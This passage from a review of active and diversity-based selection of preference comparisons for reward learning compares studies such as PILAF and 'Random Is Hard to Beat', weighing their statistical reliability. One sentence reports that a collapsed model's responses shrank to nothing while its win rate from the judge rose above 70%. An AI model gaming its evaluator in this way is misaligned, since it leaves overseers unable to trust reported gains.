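The best settings improved accuracy by 3.6 and 8.6 percentage points. Both figures are somewhat inflated because each is the best result from five settings, selected after seeing the test results. Averaged over all five, the gains are 2.9 and 5.9 points.

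The smaller test used 500 unseen prompts, so the random choice of prompts alone gives each accuracy a standard error of about 2 points. The larger gain comes from a single run. The random baseline unexpectedly did slightly worse with 2.5 times as many comparisons, which suggests that differences between runs or test sets affect the results.

None of the settings includes a term for diversity, so the method does not account for redundancy when two prompts in a group of 200 produce nearly the same feature difference. The largest gain came from favouring strong rivals, which is evidence for comparing good responses with each other, not for spreading a batch across the feature space.

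*PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) changes how the language model generates the two responses. Half of the pairs come from the current model as usual. In the other half, one response comes from a version that exaggerates what the model has learned since its starting point, and the other from a version that partly undoes it. These two responses therefore tend to differ in ways that training has already started to change.

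They trained Llama-3.1-8B with direct preference optimisation, using labels from a reward model. Their main score was the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. When they collected labels in large rounds, their method scored −12.30 and ordinary sampling scored −13.68. The next-best method, which compared a response from the current model with one from the starting model, scored −12.80. Their method matched the baselines' final rewards with about 40% less training and therefore 40% fewer labels. When they collected new labels at every training step, it scored −6.42 and ordinary sampling scored −7.11.

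Generating a pair took about 1.5 times as much computation as ordinary sampling, which matters little if labels are expensive. But Feng and colleagues labelled a pair for every prompt rather than selecting a batch from a pool. Their results show that the content of each pair matters, but leave open how much diversity across pairs helps, if at all.

### A selection rule that random choice matched

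*Random Is Hard to Beat* reports a much less favourable result for active selection. Its experiments used four models, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, trained on prompts about harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. Three reward models and three versions of GPT-5 acted as judges. In each setting, the same judge labelled the training pairs and determined the trained model's win rate against the model before training.

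The active rule first keeps the prompts for which the model is most uncertain what to write, then picks the response pairs with the largest estimated difference in reward. Random selection had the same labelling budget. It had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of model, judge and prompt type, and the active rule had the higher rate in the other 10. Many of the differences were small compared with the variation between seeds. One of the clearest differences was on harmlessness with Qwen3-1.7B and GPT-5-mini, where random selection won 85% of comparisons against the starting model and the active rule won 66%.

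The active rule took 20.2 times as long per cycle of selection and training, 181 seconds instead of 9. The labels came from other models, and the rule brought no consistent gain. The extra time would be easier to justify if the labels came from busy experts and the rule reduced the number needed.

The active rule did appear to prevent some failures. The paper tested general ability on seven standard benchmarks before and after training. For Gemma-2B on harmlessness, random selection lowered average accuracy by 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another, while the active rule kept it within half a point of its original level. In one such collapse, the model's responses shrank from 206 characters to nothing, yet its win rate according to the judge rose above 70%.

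Each of these averages comes from three seeds, and the runs differed widely. A fall of 9.6 points with a standard deviation of 15.9 would result if one run lost about 28 points and the other two hardly changed. The active rule also wasn't always safer. On general instructions, with labels from DeBERTa, the weakest judge, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.4 points on average with the active rule and gained 1.1 with random selection.

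The average loss exceeded 9 points in six combinations under random selection and three under the active rule, including two in which both collapsed. If each collapse were equally likely under either method, a split at least this uneven would occur about half the time. These results are therefore weak evidence that the active rule reduces collapses in fragile settings.

The experiment provides little evidence about diverse batches because the active rule ignores overlap. The rule's second step also conflicts with the information criteria, since it favours pairs whose winner the model already predicts confidently. Such a pair is very informative only when the model's prediction is badly wrong. The maximum-difference rule in Shen and colleagues' tests is similar, and it also did worse than their D-optimal methods. The paper leaves diversity-based selection for future work.

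### Variety inside a query, and labels from people

Diversity can also help within a single query. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) uses a vision-language model to rank several images of a robot's progress. In a drawer-opening test with three images per query, choosing images from different stages of the task raised the average success rate from 27% to 93%.

The three seeds went from 0% to 80%, from 65% to 100% and from 15% to 100%. A paired t-test on them gives a p-value of about 0.05. The gain is likely because images from different stages have large feature differences, which makes ranking them easier and more informative. However, a batch could contain many such queries that all provide the same information.

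*LEMUR* (2026), a method for learning from several teachers with different goals, reports a similar result. Selecting the most uncertain pairs from a candidate set ten times larger improved performance only modestly over uniform sampling. The amount of behaviour that each query covered mattered much more. Selecting batches from a narrow pool can't make up for behaviours that the robot never generated. *PB²* (2025) adds variety to the pool itself by training a group of policies that behave differently. It reports more distinguishable queries and faster reward learning, even when feedback was inconsistent.

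*Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (2026) learns the objective of a controller that plans a short way ahead. It chooses pairs of trajectories by a score that combines uncertainty and diversity. This rule could outperform random sampling and came closer to a controller trained on a larger set of comparisons. Because the score combines the two criteria, the gain can't be credited to diversity alone.

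Most of these studies get preference labels from a known reward or an existing model instead of people. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) used both simulated and crowd-sourced human labels. With simulated labels on 12 robot and navigation tasks, active selection with its proposed method matched or beat the other algorithms on most tasks, but did much worse on two. With human labels, none of the methods learned accurate rewards, and none did better with active selection than with random selection.

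That result concerns selection by disagreement between models, not by diversity, but it shows how a gain with simulated labels can disappear when many people provide the answers. Their preferences may differ, which violates the assumption of a single w, and the learner treats their disagreements as noise. *ActiveDPO* (2025) similarly predicts that different selection methods will perform about equally well on very noisy data.

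### Which conditions go with gains

The table compares the main tests. The last column gives the gain over the baseline in the column before it.

| Study | Pool | Batch size | Annotator | Metric | Baseline | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biyik and colleagues | 200 from 500,000 queries | 10 | Error-free simulation | Match with true weights | Top-k selection | DPP better on at least four of five tasks |
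| Shen and colleagues | 20,000 pairs | 125 to 1,000 | Reward model | Ranking and best response | Entropy, coreset, BatchBALD and others | Better and more stable |
| Feng and colleagues | None; generates each pair | All prompts in a round | Reward model | Reward minus penalty | Ordinary sampling | 1.38 |
| Cercola and colleagues | Several responses per prompt | 200 | Reward model | Reward model accuracy | Random responses | 3.6 points; 8.6 in one longer run |
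| *Random Is Hard to Beat* | Pairs from the current model | 64 per training step | Reward models and GPT-5 | Win rate | Random pairs | No consistent gain |
| *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* | Images from past behaviour | One ranking of three | Vision-language model | Task success | Uniform sampling | 66 points, three seeds |

The robot experiments had the most favourable conditions for diversity. The rewards had few features, the answers were reliable and the budget was small, so each wasted question mattered. The shortlist also made duplicates more likely, because it kept only the top 0.04% of the pool and the highest-scoring queries are often nearly the same. A method that spreads out its choices can reduce this duplication.

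Random selection from a large set of prompts avoids the redundancy that top-k selection can create, so a diverse batch can beat top-k selection by a wide margin and random selection by very little. The choice of baseline therefore matters a lot for language models, where a random batch already covers many topics and the labels are often noisy. The case for a diversity method is stronger when the pool is uneven and the rare comparisons matter.

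Fixed features also help because the distances and determinants used for selection stay fairly relevant from one round to the next. Shen and colleagues had this advantage because they trained a small network on unchanging embeddings. *Random Is Hard to Beat* updated the language model itself. The two experiments also differed in their selection rules, training methods and metrics, so we can't attribute their opposite results to any one difference.

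A larger pool of responses gives an active method more to choose from. Cercola and colleagues' method picked each pair from several responses, while the baseline compared two random ones. A larger pool is sensible because, as Han and colleagues point out, generating more responses is cheap compared with collecting human labels. But a test of diversity should include both a random baseline and a version of the active method that ignores overlap.

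A cleaner experiment would score every candidate once and build three batches from the same pool: a random one, a top-k one and one that updates the scores after each addition. Comparing the last two would measure the effect of accounting for overlap. The test set would have to be large, because the difference may be small. At an accuracy of about 60%, detecting a one-point difference at two standard errors takes roughly 19,000 comparisons per model if each model has its own test set. Testing both models on the same comparisons would reduce that number, and repeating the experiment with several seeds would show how much of the difference comes from randomness in training.
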